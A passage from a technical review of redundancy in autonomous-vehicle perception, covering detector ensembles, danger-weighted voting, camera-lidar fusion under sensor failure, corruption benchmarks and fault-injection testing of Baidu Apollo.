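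Adding cameras lowered mAP under every rule, partly because the experiment used the objects visible to the central camera as ground truth. A camera to one side records the same object at a different place in its image. For a flat object facing the car, the shift divided by the object's width in the image equals the distance between the cameras divided by the object's real width. With cameras 30 centimetres apart, the box around a pedestrian half a metre wide shifts by 60 per cent of its width. This leaves an IoU of 0.25, so even a perfect detection counts as an error unless engineers correct for the shift.

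The individual cameras' scores fit this explanation. YOLOv8n's mAP fell from 0.522 on the central view to about 0.39 on the views 30 centimetres away and 0.21–0.24 on those 60 centimetres away. Nagao and Machida attribute the drop to objects that appear displaced or hidden in the outer views. The result is therefore weak evidence against extra cameras in a car that converts all detections to shared road coordinates before comparing them.

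### Which differences between members help

The published figures also show how much two detectors' errors overlap. For a pair, 1 − coverage is the share of items on which both err, and 1 − certainty is the share on which at least one errs. The average of these two shares is the detectors' average error rate. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n both erred on 14.5 per cent of items and at least one erred on 23.2 per cent, so their average error rate was 18.8 per cent. On average, about 77 per cent of a detector's errors were therefore shared, compared with about 19 per cent if the errors were independent.

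| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Share of errors in common | Affirmative mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 77% | 0.509 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 0.847 | 0.725 | 72% | 0.487 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.913 | 0.749 | 51% | 0.588 |
| RT-DETR and RetinaNet | 0.918 | 0.731 | 47% | 0.591 |
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 36% | 0.551 |

Even FCOS and SSD, the pair with the least overlap, shared nearly twice as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. The YOLO detectors are successive releases of one design by the same developer, and an object that is hard for one release tends to be hard for the next. Adding a second release therefore mostly repeats the first one's misses, while any new false alarms still enter the vote. Together, the three YOLO detectors had a coverage of only 0.869. Their mAP was at most 0.494 under any rule, lower than the 0.522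 of YOLOv8n alone.

However, low overlap did not guarantee a good ensemble. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair, yet FCOS alone reached an mAP of 0.570 and the pair only 0.551. SSD made errors that FCOS did not, which lowered the overlap but also added mistakes. Nagao and Machida suggest choosing a third member that has low certainty with both existing ones. By that criterion, RT-DETR was the best addition to FCOS and SSD. It raised coverage to 0.947, the highest of any triple, but the triple's best mAP was 0.557, still below FCOS alone. Engineers therefore need to check each candidate's own accuracy as well as its overlap with the others.

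Machida had compared three sources of difference in 2019, on about 2,500 test images of Belgian traffic signs:

| Members | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One neural network | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Neural network, random forest and support vector machine | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Three neural networks of different architecture | 97.5% | 87.3% |
| One neural network on four versions of each image | 96.6% | 65.8% |

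The random forest and the support vector machine are older learning methods. In the last row, the network processed the original image and copies that Machida had shifted, rotated or covered with noise. Using different architectures gave the highest coverage and kept the most certainty. Altering the images needed no further training, but it could introduce errors. The network misread 31 of 45 stop signs after a rotation of 20 degrees. It had misread three signs in the original images, and it misread them in every altered copy too.

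Related work also often uses different architectures. In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida (2024) combined a transformer with other types of network. In *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, Jaß and Thomas used three architectures to find rail tracks in a single image.

Higher coverage does not ensure that a majority vote will be right. In Machida's tests on 10,000 handwritten digits, the neural network misread 109, the random forest 293 and the support vector machine 296. If the errors were independent, a majority vote would fail on about 15 digits. From the measured overlaps between the models' errors, Machida calculated that it would fail on 193 (1.93 per cent). That is more than the neural network misread alone, because the two weaker models often outvoted it when it was right.

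### Voting rules that account for danger

Traffic-sign recognition is easier to analyse than object detection because each image contains one sign and the ensemble members only have to classify it. Some confusions are much more dangerous than others. A car that mistakes a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign may speed up, whereas confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing does little harm.

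Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, built this difference into the vote. They scored each confusion 0 if it was harmless, 1 if it was minor and 10 if it could cause a serious accident. A model's risk is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by how often the model makes that confusion. Its weight in the vote is inversely proportional to its risk. They measured the risks on half of the 12,630 test images of a German traffic-sign benchmark and kept the other half for evaluation. Of the three networks, EfficientNetB0 had the lowest risk and received a weight of 0.573. VGG16 received 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

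In a hard vote, each network picks one sign, and the sign with the most weight wins. EfficientNetB0 decides every weighted hard vote because its weight of 0.573 exceeds one half. In a soft vote, each network assigns a probability to every sign, and the system multiplies these by the network weights and adds them up. Suppose that EfficientNetB0 gives "80" a probability of 0.55 and "30" a probability of 0.45, while VGG16 gives "30" 0.9 and AlexNet gives it 0.7. The weighted total for "30" is 0.573 × 0.45 + 0.301 × 0.9 + 0.126 × 0.7 = 0.62, so "30" wins even though EfficientNetB0 slightly favours "80".

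The weights reflect each network's overall record, not how dangerous a particular mistake would be. If the networks' votes are split between "30" and "80", the system picks the sign with the higher total, even though mistaking a 30 limit for an 80 limit is much worse than the reverse. A rule that accounted for the harm of each possible answer could choose the lower limit.

Gao and colleagues also tested the ensemble on images they had altered to mislead the networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that most increases a network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, ten in this case, and usually finds a more damaging change. Both keep the alteration within a set limit, here 0.03 or 0.05.

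The ensembles and the separate networks were apparently tested on different attacked images, so their results may not be directly comparable. The weighted hard vote should always match EfficientNetB0, and it did so exactly on unaltered images in the same part of the study. Under PGD at a limit of 0.03, however, the vote was right on 60.7 per cent of images and EfficientNetB0 on 55.5 per cent. The paper does not state which network the attack images targeted. For the attacks, the following table uses the weighted hard vote as the best available estimate of how EfficientNetB0 would do on the ensemble's images. Numbers in brackets are counts of serious confusions among 6,315 images.

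| Images | Majority vote | EfficientNetB0 | Weighted soft vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, first random split | 97.88% (17) | 98.13% (17) | 98.40% (11) |
| Unaltered, second random split | 97.89% (16) | 98.16% (16) | 98.35% (14) |
| FGSM, limit 0.05 | 97.57% (14) | 97.78% (21) | 98.13% (13) |
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 61.69% (324) | 60.86% (64) | 62.17% (48) |

The weighted soft vote had the highest accuracy and the fewest serious confusions in every row, but its lead was small on unaltered images. It made six fewer serious confusions than EfficientNetB0 on the first split and two fewer on the second. The plain majority vote was less accurate than EfficientNetB0 on both splits. When all three networks disagreed, Gao and colleagues had it use the answer of AlexNet, the weakest one. PGD probably made such disagreements common, which would explain the 324 serious confusions.

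The use of probabilities may matter more than the particular weights. Gao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to propose weights from the same error data, and its weights were more even. A soft vote with those weights was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 98.50 and 98.61 per cent, and made 13 and 14 serious confusions.

Under PGD, no version of the ensemble was right on much more than 62 per cent of the images. Gao and colleagues emphasise the improvement over AlexNet alone, which was right on 41.6 per cent at the higher limit. The ensemble was about one percentage point more accurate than EfficientNetB0, which was right on an estimated 60.9 per cent, and made a quarter fewer serious confusions. The same alterations misled several networks, so voting could correct only a few of the resulting errors.

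### Withholding an answer

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, measured how much the errors of three models overlapped on the German benchmark. AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet were right on 96.0, 92.1 and 93.0 per cent of the images. For each pair, they divided the number of shared errors by the larger of the two error counts. The average was 0.37, more than seven times the value expected if the errors were independent.

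With an average error rate p and an overlap α, their general formula for a majority of three gives

failure rate = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p.

For p = 0.063 and α = 0.37, the majority is right on 94.7 per cent of images, which is better than the average member but worse than AlexNet. The paper's table lists 98.9 per cent, but that figure comes from a later version of the formula in which a misplaced bracket multiplies the first term by p twice.

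Wen and colleagues rate a two-version system above a three-version one. The two-version system gives no output when its members disagree, and a withheld output does not count as an error. At the same p and α, the pair would be wrong on 2.3 per cent of images, withhold its answer on a further 7.9 per cent and be right on about 90 per cent. Withholding an answer may be acceptable for a traffic sign that the camera will record again a moment later. Wen and colleagues add that the advantage disappears where skipping an output is unsafe, as with a pedestrian close ahead.

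### From image scores to driving

None of these scores reflects the order of errors in time, which matters greatly for a moving car. Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 10 of 100 frames. If the misses are scattered, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres during each one. If they are consecutive, it covers about 14 metres without detecting the pedestrian. An ensemble that removes scattered misses but leaves the long runs could improve its image score considerably but prevent few collisions.

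The distance at which a car detects an object also matters. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which tests five detectors on stop signs, treats low confidence as unsafe once the car is within its stopping distance of the sign. To estimate the consequences of detection errors, engineers have to connect the errors to a vehicle's controls. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), researchers trained an obstacle detector on real traffic images, built a statistical model of its errors and used that model in a simulated car following another. The simulated car applied its emergency brakes only for an obstacle detected within 10 metres. The researchers could then estimate the probability that detection errors would cause a collision if the leading car stopped suddenly.

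A driving system may also perceive a scene correctly and still act wrongly. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines driving models that plan a path from camera images and can perceive an obstacle without braking for it. In 24 reconstructed scenes, the model replanned repeatedly as it approached a stationary vehicle added to the scene. Front collisions rose from about a quarter of the runs without the vehicle to about four fifths with it. A better detector or a larger ensemble of detectors would not by itself correct this failure.

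## Experiments that corrupt or remove sensor data in recorded drives

To measure how much a second kind of sensor helps, researchers corrupt or remove one sensor's data in a recorded drive and run the perception system on the result. Tests on camera images alone cannot show this, because detectors that share a camera are all affected by its faults. The objects in the recording are already labelled with boxes, so researchers can measure how far accuracy drops.

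### How researchers damage a recording

Most of these experiments use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. The recording car carried six cameras covering all directions, a 32-beam lidar and five radars, though most studies don't use the radar data. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the object's true centre, measured along the ground. The nuScenes mAP averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, so its values are not comparable with Nagao and Machida's, which depend on overlap.

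Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, used these settings, among others:

| Fault | Change to the recording | Mildest | Harshest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera failure | Remove some of the six views | 2 views | 5 views |
| Coarser lidar | Remove some of the 32 beams | 8 beams | 20 beams |
| Lidar interference | Add false points | 3% | 12% |
| Misalignment | Rotate one sensor's data against the other's | 1°, probability 0.2 | 3°, probability 0.6 |
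| Delay | Repeat an old frame | probability 0.2 | probability 0.6 |
| Fog | Simulate reduced visibility | 300 m | 50 m |
| Snow | Simulate snowfall | 5 mm per hour | 70 mm per hour |

Misalignment and delay leave each sensor's data intact, but the data from different sensors no longer matches. A rotational misalignment of 3 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by 2.6 metres. If the lidar data lags by a tenth of a second, an oncoming car at 50 km/h appears 1.4 metres from where the camera shows it.

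Researchers standardised such tests in 2023. The nuScenes-C benchmark simulates 27 kinds of corruption, from weather to misalignment, and nuScenes-R simulates sensor failures. RoboBEV, also from 2023, tests detectors that convert camera images into a bird's-eye map. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five camera-lidar detectors against ten kinds of corruption. Liu and colleagues then added faults that affect cameras and lidar at the same time.

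They also found that accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to robustness. They compared six detectors using the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. IS-Fusion had the highest score on clean data but kept only 62 per cent of it on average under corruption. CMT scored slightly lower on clean data and kept 67 per cent.

### Why a merged network can do worse than one sensor

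In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) removed all lidar data from the input of BEVFusion, a network that merges camera and lidar features in a bird's-eye map. Its mAP fell from 0.669 to zero. A camera-only network scored 0.326 on the same scenes. The images therefore contained enough information to find many objects, but BEVFusion could not use it without lidar.

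BEVFusion depends on lidar because of how it is trained. It computes one feature map from the camera images and another from the lidar points, stacks them and passes them through further layers. In ordinary training, both maps always contain data. Because only the lidar measures distance directly, the later layers come to rely mainly on the lidar map and use the camera map to refine the result. When the lidar fails, the camera features are as good as before, but the later layers have learned to use them only alongside lidar features.

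In a much simplified example of the effect, a network reports an object whenever 0.8 × lidar evidence + 0.3 × camera evidence exceeds 0.5, with each kind of evidence between 0 and 1. An object that is clear to both sensors scores 1.1. It still scores 0.8 without the cameras, so the network reports it, but it scores only 0.3 without the lidar, so the network misses it however clear the image is. A network trained on images alone would have given the camera evidence enough weight to pass the threshold.

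Real networks show the same asymmetry. BEVFusion still scored 0.562 without cameras in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But a merged network that loses its cameras can perform worse than one built for lidar alone. TransFusion, another merged detector, scored 0.616 without cameras in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Its lidar-only version scores 0.651, according to figures that Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) compiled in *SARFusion*. TransFusion scores zero without lidar because it uses the sensors in series, with the images only refining candidate objects found in the lidar data.

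A partly working lidar can be worse than no lidar at all. When Zhang and colleagues limited the lidar to the 120 degrees in front of the car, BEVFusion scored 0.202, worse than the camera-only network, even though its six cameras still worked.

### Training with sensors removed at random

The simplest remedy is sensor dropout, which removes a whole sensor from some of the training examples. Zhang and colleagues kept both sensors in half of the examples, removed the lidar from a quarter and the cameras from the other quarter. When the lidar is missing, the network can reduce its training error only by finding objects in the images. In the simplified network, this would raise the camera weight until the images alone were enough to find the objects.

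Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, used a more systematic version. They trained on each example three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar alone and once with cameras alone. Their network averages the two feature maps if both sensors are present, and passes on the remaining map unchanged if one is missing. The same later layers process the result in every case, so they have to learn to work with either sensor.

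Sensor dropout needs no extra hardware or networks, but the same layers have to handle both complete and incomplete data, and training them for one may make them worse at the other.

### Separate experts and a gate

Park and colleagues' detector, MoME, reduces this competition by using three experts, which draw on the camera features, the lidar features or both. It starts from a fixed set of queries, each of which stands for a possible object at a certain position. For each query:

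1. The gate examines the camera and lidar features in a small window around that position.
2. It calculates a probability for each of the three experts.
3. The expert with the highest probability processes the query and outputs a box, a class and a confidence score.

Park and colleagues first train the experts on undamaged data. They then freeze the experts and train only the gate, removing the lidar data from a third of the examples and the camera data from another third. The correct choice is the camera expert when the lidar is missing, the lidar expert when the cameras are missing, and the combined expert otherwise.

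Only one expert processes each query, so the system never produces three judgements of the same object that an engineer could compare afterwards. The experts also depend on the same camera and lidar encoders and, according to Park and colleagues, share weights. All three could therefore fail on a kind of object that these shared components never learned to represent.

Running all three experts and keeping the most confident result would produce separate judgements, but its mAP on undamaged data was only 0.334, compared with 0.703 for a single combined network. Park and colleagues blame the confidence scores, which are not on a common scale. If the camera expert gives a badly placed box a score of 0.9 and the lidar expert gives an accurate one 0.7, the system keeps the badly placed one. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding separate branches without a gate lowered mAP from 0.707 to 0.524.

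The gate adds little computing time. MoME took 274 milliseconds per frame, compared with 270 for the single network and 310 for all three experts in parallel. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 3.8 metres in 274 milliseconds, so all three versions would be too slow for a moving car on the hardware Park and colleagues used.

Grace-BEV, Zhang and colleagues' own design, has two experts that convert camera images into a bird's-eye map, one with help from the lidar and one without. One gate uses statistics of the lidar features to set a single weight for mixing the two experts' outputs across the whole scene. A second gate then adjusts the weights of the mixed camera features and the lidar features at each position before they merge. The expert that works without lidar trains first, so the network has a usable camera pathway before it learns to rely on lidar.

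### Results on the same recordings

Zhang and colleagues tested several designs on the same nuScenes scenes. UniBEV uses similar methods to convert both sensors' data into bird's-eye maps. CMT is a merged detector that trained with sensor dropout, and MEFormer combines the predictions of several decoding branches. The scores are mAP:

| Detector | All sensors | No lidar | No cameras | Lidar covers 120° | 4 of 32 lidar beams |
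|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.000 | 0.562 | 0.202 | 0.412 |
| BEVFusion with sensor dropout | 0.561 | 0.121 | 0.441 | 0.118 | 0.181 |
| UniBEV | 0.632 | 0.335 | 0.571 | 0.389 | 0.453 |
| CMT | 0.697 | 0.378 | 0.610 | 0.417 | 0.524 |
| MoME | 0.703 | 0.406 | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.534 |
| MEFormer | 0.705 | 0.410 | 0.621 | 0.499 | 0.543 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 0.683 | 0.328 | 0.636 | 0.411 | 0.469 |

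In this test, sensor dropout raised BEVFusion's score without lidar to 0.121 but lowered every other score, including the one without cameras. The lower scores may be due as much to the training procedure as to the method, because Essl and colleagues got much better results from a modified BEVFusion. Their network scored 0.674 with both sensors, 0.645 with lidar alone and 0.200 with cameras alone, compared with 0.669, 0.564 and 0.011 for their standard version. CMT's results also show that a network can learn to handle a missing sensor without losing accuracy when both sensors work. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that, after training with sensor dropout, a detector kept 85 per cent of its mAP without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar.

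The gate in MoME helped most when the damage affected only some directions. MoME beat CMT by 0.069 when the lidar covered only 120 degrees, but by just 0.004 without cameras and 0.028 without lidar. A lidar that covers only the road ahead can help detect a car in front but not a cyclist behind, so the best expert depends on the object's position. Park and colleagues confirmed this by letting the gate examine the whole scene instead of a small window, which lowered the score with a 120-degree lidar from 0.506 to 0.257 but barely changed the scores for a complete loss of lidar or cameras.

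MEFormer did slightly better than MoME in every column, by at most 0.013. Measurements of MoME itself differ by more than that. Park and colleagues reported scores up to 0.022 higher than Zhang and colleagues did. The table is therefore evidence that several designs avoid the collapse, but it doesn't support a ranking of the best ones.

None of them comes close to full accuracy without lidar. Even MEFormer loses about 42 per cent of its mAP. Grace-BEV scores 0.328, almost the same as the camera-only network's 0.326. Its design restores camera-only accuracy, a large improvement on zero, but cannot replace the missing distance measurements.

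Much of this benefit may not require a learned gate. Zhang and colleagues replaced the first gate in Grace-BEV with a fixed rule that set the mixing weight from the density of lidar points. Across five kinds of sensor failure, the learned gate averaged 0.489, the fixed rule 0.451, and always using the expert that works without lidar 0.391. Some engineers might accept the rule's lower score because the rule is much easier to check than a learned gate.

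Training a network to handle the complete loss of one sensor does not necessarily prepare it for milder damage. Essl and colleagues tested their detector on five kinds of corruption from MultiCorrupt, including fewer lidar beams, fog on the camera images and misalignment. It kept 76.8 per cent of its clean NDS on average, against 74.9 per cent for the standard BEVFusion. With the harshest reduction in beams, it scored 0.319, while BEVFusion scored 0.305 and UniBEV 0.398.

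### Faults and weather that affect both sensors

Some benchmarks damage both sensors at once, which comes closer to a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several members.

Liu and colleagues found that missing camera views or incomplete lidar echoes alone had little effect on their detectors' performance, but both faults together reduced it substantially. The detectors could rely on either sensor when the other was faulty, so testing only one fault at a time can make a system seem much safer than it is.

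Simulated snow had an even stronger effect. Zhang and colleagues altered the camera images, deleted lidar points and added false ones. At the fourth of five levels of snow, BEVFusion scored 0.070, while CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, scored 0.119. A camera-only detector scored zero at that level, so the images probably lowered BEVFusion's score. Grace-BEV raised it to 0.121, about the same as CenterPoint's. At the fifth level, no detector scored more than 0.026, and a gate that chooses the better sensor could not help much because both were nearly useless.

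MoME's gate hardly reacted to bad weather. It sent 94 per cent of queries to the combined expert on clean data, 99 per cent in fog and 95 per cent in snow. MoME still scored 0.679 in fog, compared with 0.663 for CMT, but the choice of expert can explain little of that lead. The gate was trained only with sensor data that was complete or entirely missing, not with degraded data such as foggy images.

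Zhao and colleagues tried to correct this in SARFusion, a similar detector with three branches. Its gate combines the local features around each query with a summary of the whole scene. The summary is trained to match a text description of the weather and time of day. SARFusion scored 0.692 in simulated fog, a reported lead of 0.078 over the next best detector, CMT.

That lead is doubtful for two reasons. Zhao and colleagues did not include MoME in their weather comparison, and its published score would reduce the lead to 0.013. They also give CMT 0.614 in fog, while Park and colleagues give it 0.663, a figure that Zhao and colleagues list under strong sunlight. Similarly, 0.626 is CMT's score in snow in one paper and in rain in the other. One team may have put scores under the wrong headings.

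A gate would have to learn about more than weather. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 objects in nuScenes and two other datasets. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where designers usually trust lidar more. Detection depended more on lidar behind the car than in front of it. These gaps occurred in ordinary recordings, so a gate that always favours lidar at short range could discard correct camera detections even when no sensor has failed.

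### Choosing a detector when computing time is short

A gate can also choose how much computation to use. The router in *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (Roy, Aggarwal and Yin, August 2026) chooses among four versions of a camera detector: a large or a small model, each at high or low image resolution. All four use the same camera, so the router cannot switch to lidar when the camera is faulty.

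The router checks each image for blur, poor exposure and blockage. It measures blur from the sharpness of edges, exposure from the distribution of brightness, and blockage from how many visual features it can track between frames. For each symptom, a hidden Markov model estimates whether the image is normal, degrading, faulty or recovering. Such a model infers an unseen state from a series of noisy measurements. The router uses the highest of the three fault probabilities as its estimate for the frame. A second model uses recent processing times to estimate whether other software is competing for the processor.

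Roy and colleagues suspected that the two problems occur together. Rough ground, for instance, can throw mud on the lens while also making the car's control software work harder. Their router therefore treats a camera fault as a warning of a busy processor:

P(busy) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − κf),

where c is the probability of a busy processor judged from processing times, f is the probability of a camera fault, and κ sets how strongly a fault counts. The fitted value of κ was about 0.8. If c is 0.3 and f is 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.80. A router that ignored the fault would use 0.3 and might start the large model with too little time to finish.

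When Roy and colleagues made the processor busy during camera faults, the router missed deadlines 1.1 to 9.4 percentage points less often than one that handled the two problems separately. The difference was statistically significant in five of six conditions. In fog, the share of missed deadlines fell from 42.3 to 32.9 per cent. But accuracy, measured by agreement with the largest model, fell from 0.954 to 0.861. That measure is weak, because the four versions ranked differently when Roy and colleagues compared them with real annotations. A simple threshold worked as well as the formula.

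They then checked whether camera faults and heavy computing loads coincide in real data, running 24 tests across eight recordings of bad weather and three measures of workload. After correcting for the number of tests and repeating the one promising result, they had no confirmed link. The router solves a problem that they created in the experiment but did not find in the recordings. It could still be useful on a vehicle where the link exists, but nobody has shown that such vehicles are common.

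### How far the results apply to real faults

Most of these faults are synthetic and unusually easy to recognise. The experiments remove a camera by replacing its image with zeros, and a lidar by supplying no points. A real camera might repeat an old frame or deliver a slightly blurred picture that still looks plausible. Averages can hide the differences between faults. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports a loss of only 0.067 mAP averaged over the corruptions in nuScenes-C, but a car meets one condition at a time, and the loss under that condition may be larger.

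Recordings of real bad conditions do not settle how realistic the simulations are, because they change several things at once. In Park and colleagues' comparison, BEVFusion scored 0.428 in the real night scenes of nuScenes, whereas it scored 0.621 in Zhang and colleagues' harshest simulated night. This gap does not show that the simulation is too mild. CenterPoint also scored only 0.354 in the real night scenes, compared with 0.562 overall, even though darkness does not impair its lidar. Much of the drop must therefore come from something else, such as the objects that those scenes contain. Simulation can isolate one cause but may model it inaccurately.

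Many systems also train on the faults that researchers later use to test them. When Zhang and colleagues trained Grace-BEV with the cameras removed in half of the examples but the lidar always present, it scored 0.052 without lidar instead of 0.328. A good result with a missing lidar is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle faults its designers did not foresee. Partial damage is a better test for MoME, because its gate had trained only on complete losses. MoME did help in those tests, but unevenly.

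Two recent designs try to avoid listing faults in advance. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, train only on undamaged data. Their network separates information shared by the camera and lidar features, such as an object's position and size, from information that only one sensor provides. If fog blurs the image and shortens the lidar's range, each sensor may still preserve some of the shared information. They report that, on every kind of corruption, their network was the most accurate of the detectors they compared. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, train a monitor to measure how far an image departs from clean ones, regardless of the detector's confidence. The monitor also responded to corruptions that differed from those in its training, but the main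 tests used everyday photographs and no lidar.

In a recorded drive, the car follows the same path whatever the detector outputs. The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres, so a test can miss a short gap in detection. In the complete-loss tests, the sensor is missing from the start, so they do not measure how quickly a system detects a fault. Roy and colleagues' fault estimates lagged by three to six frames. Researchers have to inject faults into software that is driving, such as Baidu Apollo, to find out whether an mAP of 0.41 without lidar is enough for a car to stop safely.

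## Fault injection while the car is driving

In a closed-loop test, the perception system's output controls a simulated or real car. A missed object can then lead to a collision, and a false detection can stop the car in traffic. Such a test can reverse how two systems ranked in an image test, because a system that makes many harmless errors may drive more safely than one that makes a few errors at critical moments.

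### When a detection error changes the drive

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) works out which missed objects matter to a simple braking controller. The controller calculates the braking required for each object and applies the largest value. Suppose a car approaches a queue at 50 km/h. A stationary van 40 metres ahead requires a deceleration of 2.4 m/s², and a lorry 80 metres ahead requires 1.2 m/s². If the detector misses the lorry, the car's braking doesn't change. But if there is also a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car needs to brake at 4.8 m/s², and it brakes only half as hard as it should if the detector misses the pedestrian. An image score such as mAP penalises both misses equally.

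Only a small part of the scene usually affects braking. Pham Cong and colleagues' system detects objects in a low-resolution image, then re-examines only the regions where a detection could change the car's action. In 97.5 to 98.7 per cent of frames, this led to the same action as processing the whole image at higher resolution, while using about a quarter of the pixels. Other manoeuvres depend on other regions, so a car in the next lane may not matter until the planner evaluates a lane change.

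The same data fault can be much more dangerous in one manoeuvre than in another. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested camera-based driving software on an embedded computer connected to a simulator. With 10 per cent of the camera frames missing, the car completed 94 per cent of its runs when following another vehicle, 89 per cent on sharp bends and only 55 per cent when overtaking. They attribute the difference to overtaking relying more on consistent sensing over time.

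A car can also recover from a brief error. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a driving system withstood single random faults, and when injected errors made it speed up, it compensated by braking. But small errors can build up. A slight steering error changes the car's position and therefore what its sensors record, which may cause further errors.

Some researchers have tried to build these consequences into the score. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed judging detections by their influence on a planner. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that one planner-based score had a correlation of 0.78 with driving performance in simulation, but scores based on mAP predicted it better. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*,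 found a weaker link between errors on recorded data and driving performance than earlier studies had. They examined the errors of complete driving models, whereas the 2023 comparison fed the output of different detectors to one planner, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. Even a strong correlation across detectors would not show how a particular detector behaves when a bump knocks its lidar out of position.

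The planner also limits what good detection can achieve. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners received the true objects within the cameras' view. One succeeded in 89.7 per cent of simulated events and the other in only 56.8 per cent. Improving the detections helped the first planner with all three detectors tested, but helped the second with only two.

### How FADE searches for harmful faults

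In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected sensor faults into Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, while it drove in a simulator. Apollo processes camera images and lidar points with separate networks and fuses the results, so its camera and lidar channels are members of an ensemble.

Their method, FADE, models 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault. Some result from damage, such as a cracked lens, and others from the surroundings, such as mist on the lens or pulses from another car's lidar. Each model has adjustable settings, such as the length, angle and transparency of raindrop streaks, or the angles by which a deflected lidar has turned.

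A violation during fault injection does not prove that the fault caused it. In the experiments described in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022), even runs without any injection included a few collisions and ignored red lights. FADE therefore first runs each scenario without the fault and continues only if the car commits no violation. The search then works as follows:

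1. FADE creates four versions of the fault with random settings and runs the same scenario with each.
2. It scores each version by how much closer the car came to a collision than in the fault-free run, and by how far the car strayed from its fault-free path.
3. It selects the most harmful versions, exchanges settings between them and alters some settings at random to create new versions.
4. It stops when the best four versions stay the same for three generations.

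FADE recognises four kinds of violation: colliding, obstructing another road user, speeding or running a red light, and failing to reach a destination that the car reached without the fault. A fault counts as harmful in a scenario only if more than five versions cause a violation, which reduces the risk that one unlucky run decides the result. Tian and colleagues used 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times.

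FADE searches for harmful settings, so its counts should not be read as rates to expect on the road. If one setting in five causes a violation in a certain scenario, a random fault would be harmless four times out of five. But a search that tried 40 settings would find about eight harmful ones even by chance, and the scenario would count in full. When Tian and colleagues tried the same number of random settings, they found fewer violations. FADE also requires other road users to start within sensor range and share part of the car's route, so it leaves out driving on an empty road.

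The counts also depend on how researchers model a fault. Tian and colleagues repeated some tests with the same scenarios and search, but used similar faults from an existing corruption benchmark. Misaligned sensors caused violations in an average of 52.5 scenarios with the benchmark's model and 95.9 with FADE's. For excessive brightness, the averages were 9.6 and 28.1.

FADE can also count a safe response as a violation. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that scores based on reaching a goal can treat a correct stop and a failure alike. If Apollo recognised a lidar fault and pulled over safely, it would not reach its destination, and FADE would record a violation. Tian and colleagues left assessing the severity of violations for future work, so the totals do not distinguish such a stop from a collision with a pedestrian.

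### Why lidar faults did more harm

The following table gives the average number of scenarios, out of 100, in which each fault caused violations:

| Camera fault | Scenarios | Camera fault | Scenarios | Lidar fault | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | White balance shift | 9.4 | Deflection | 95.0 |
| Colour noise | 33.3 | Ice on lens | 2.7 | Displacement | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Dust on lens | 1.8 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
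| Covered lens | 25.8 | Deflection | 0.6 | Rain, snow or mud on sensor | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Displacement | 0.6 | Pulses from other lidars | 78.6 |
| Mud spots on lens | 24.9 | Lens brightness change | 0.5 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Snow on lens | 22.6 | Dirt inside camera | 0.4 | Beam loss | 60.8 |
| Raindrops on lens | 10.2 | Mist on lens | 0.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |

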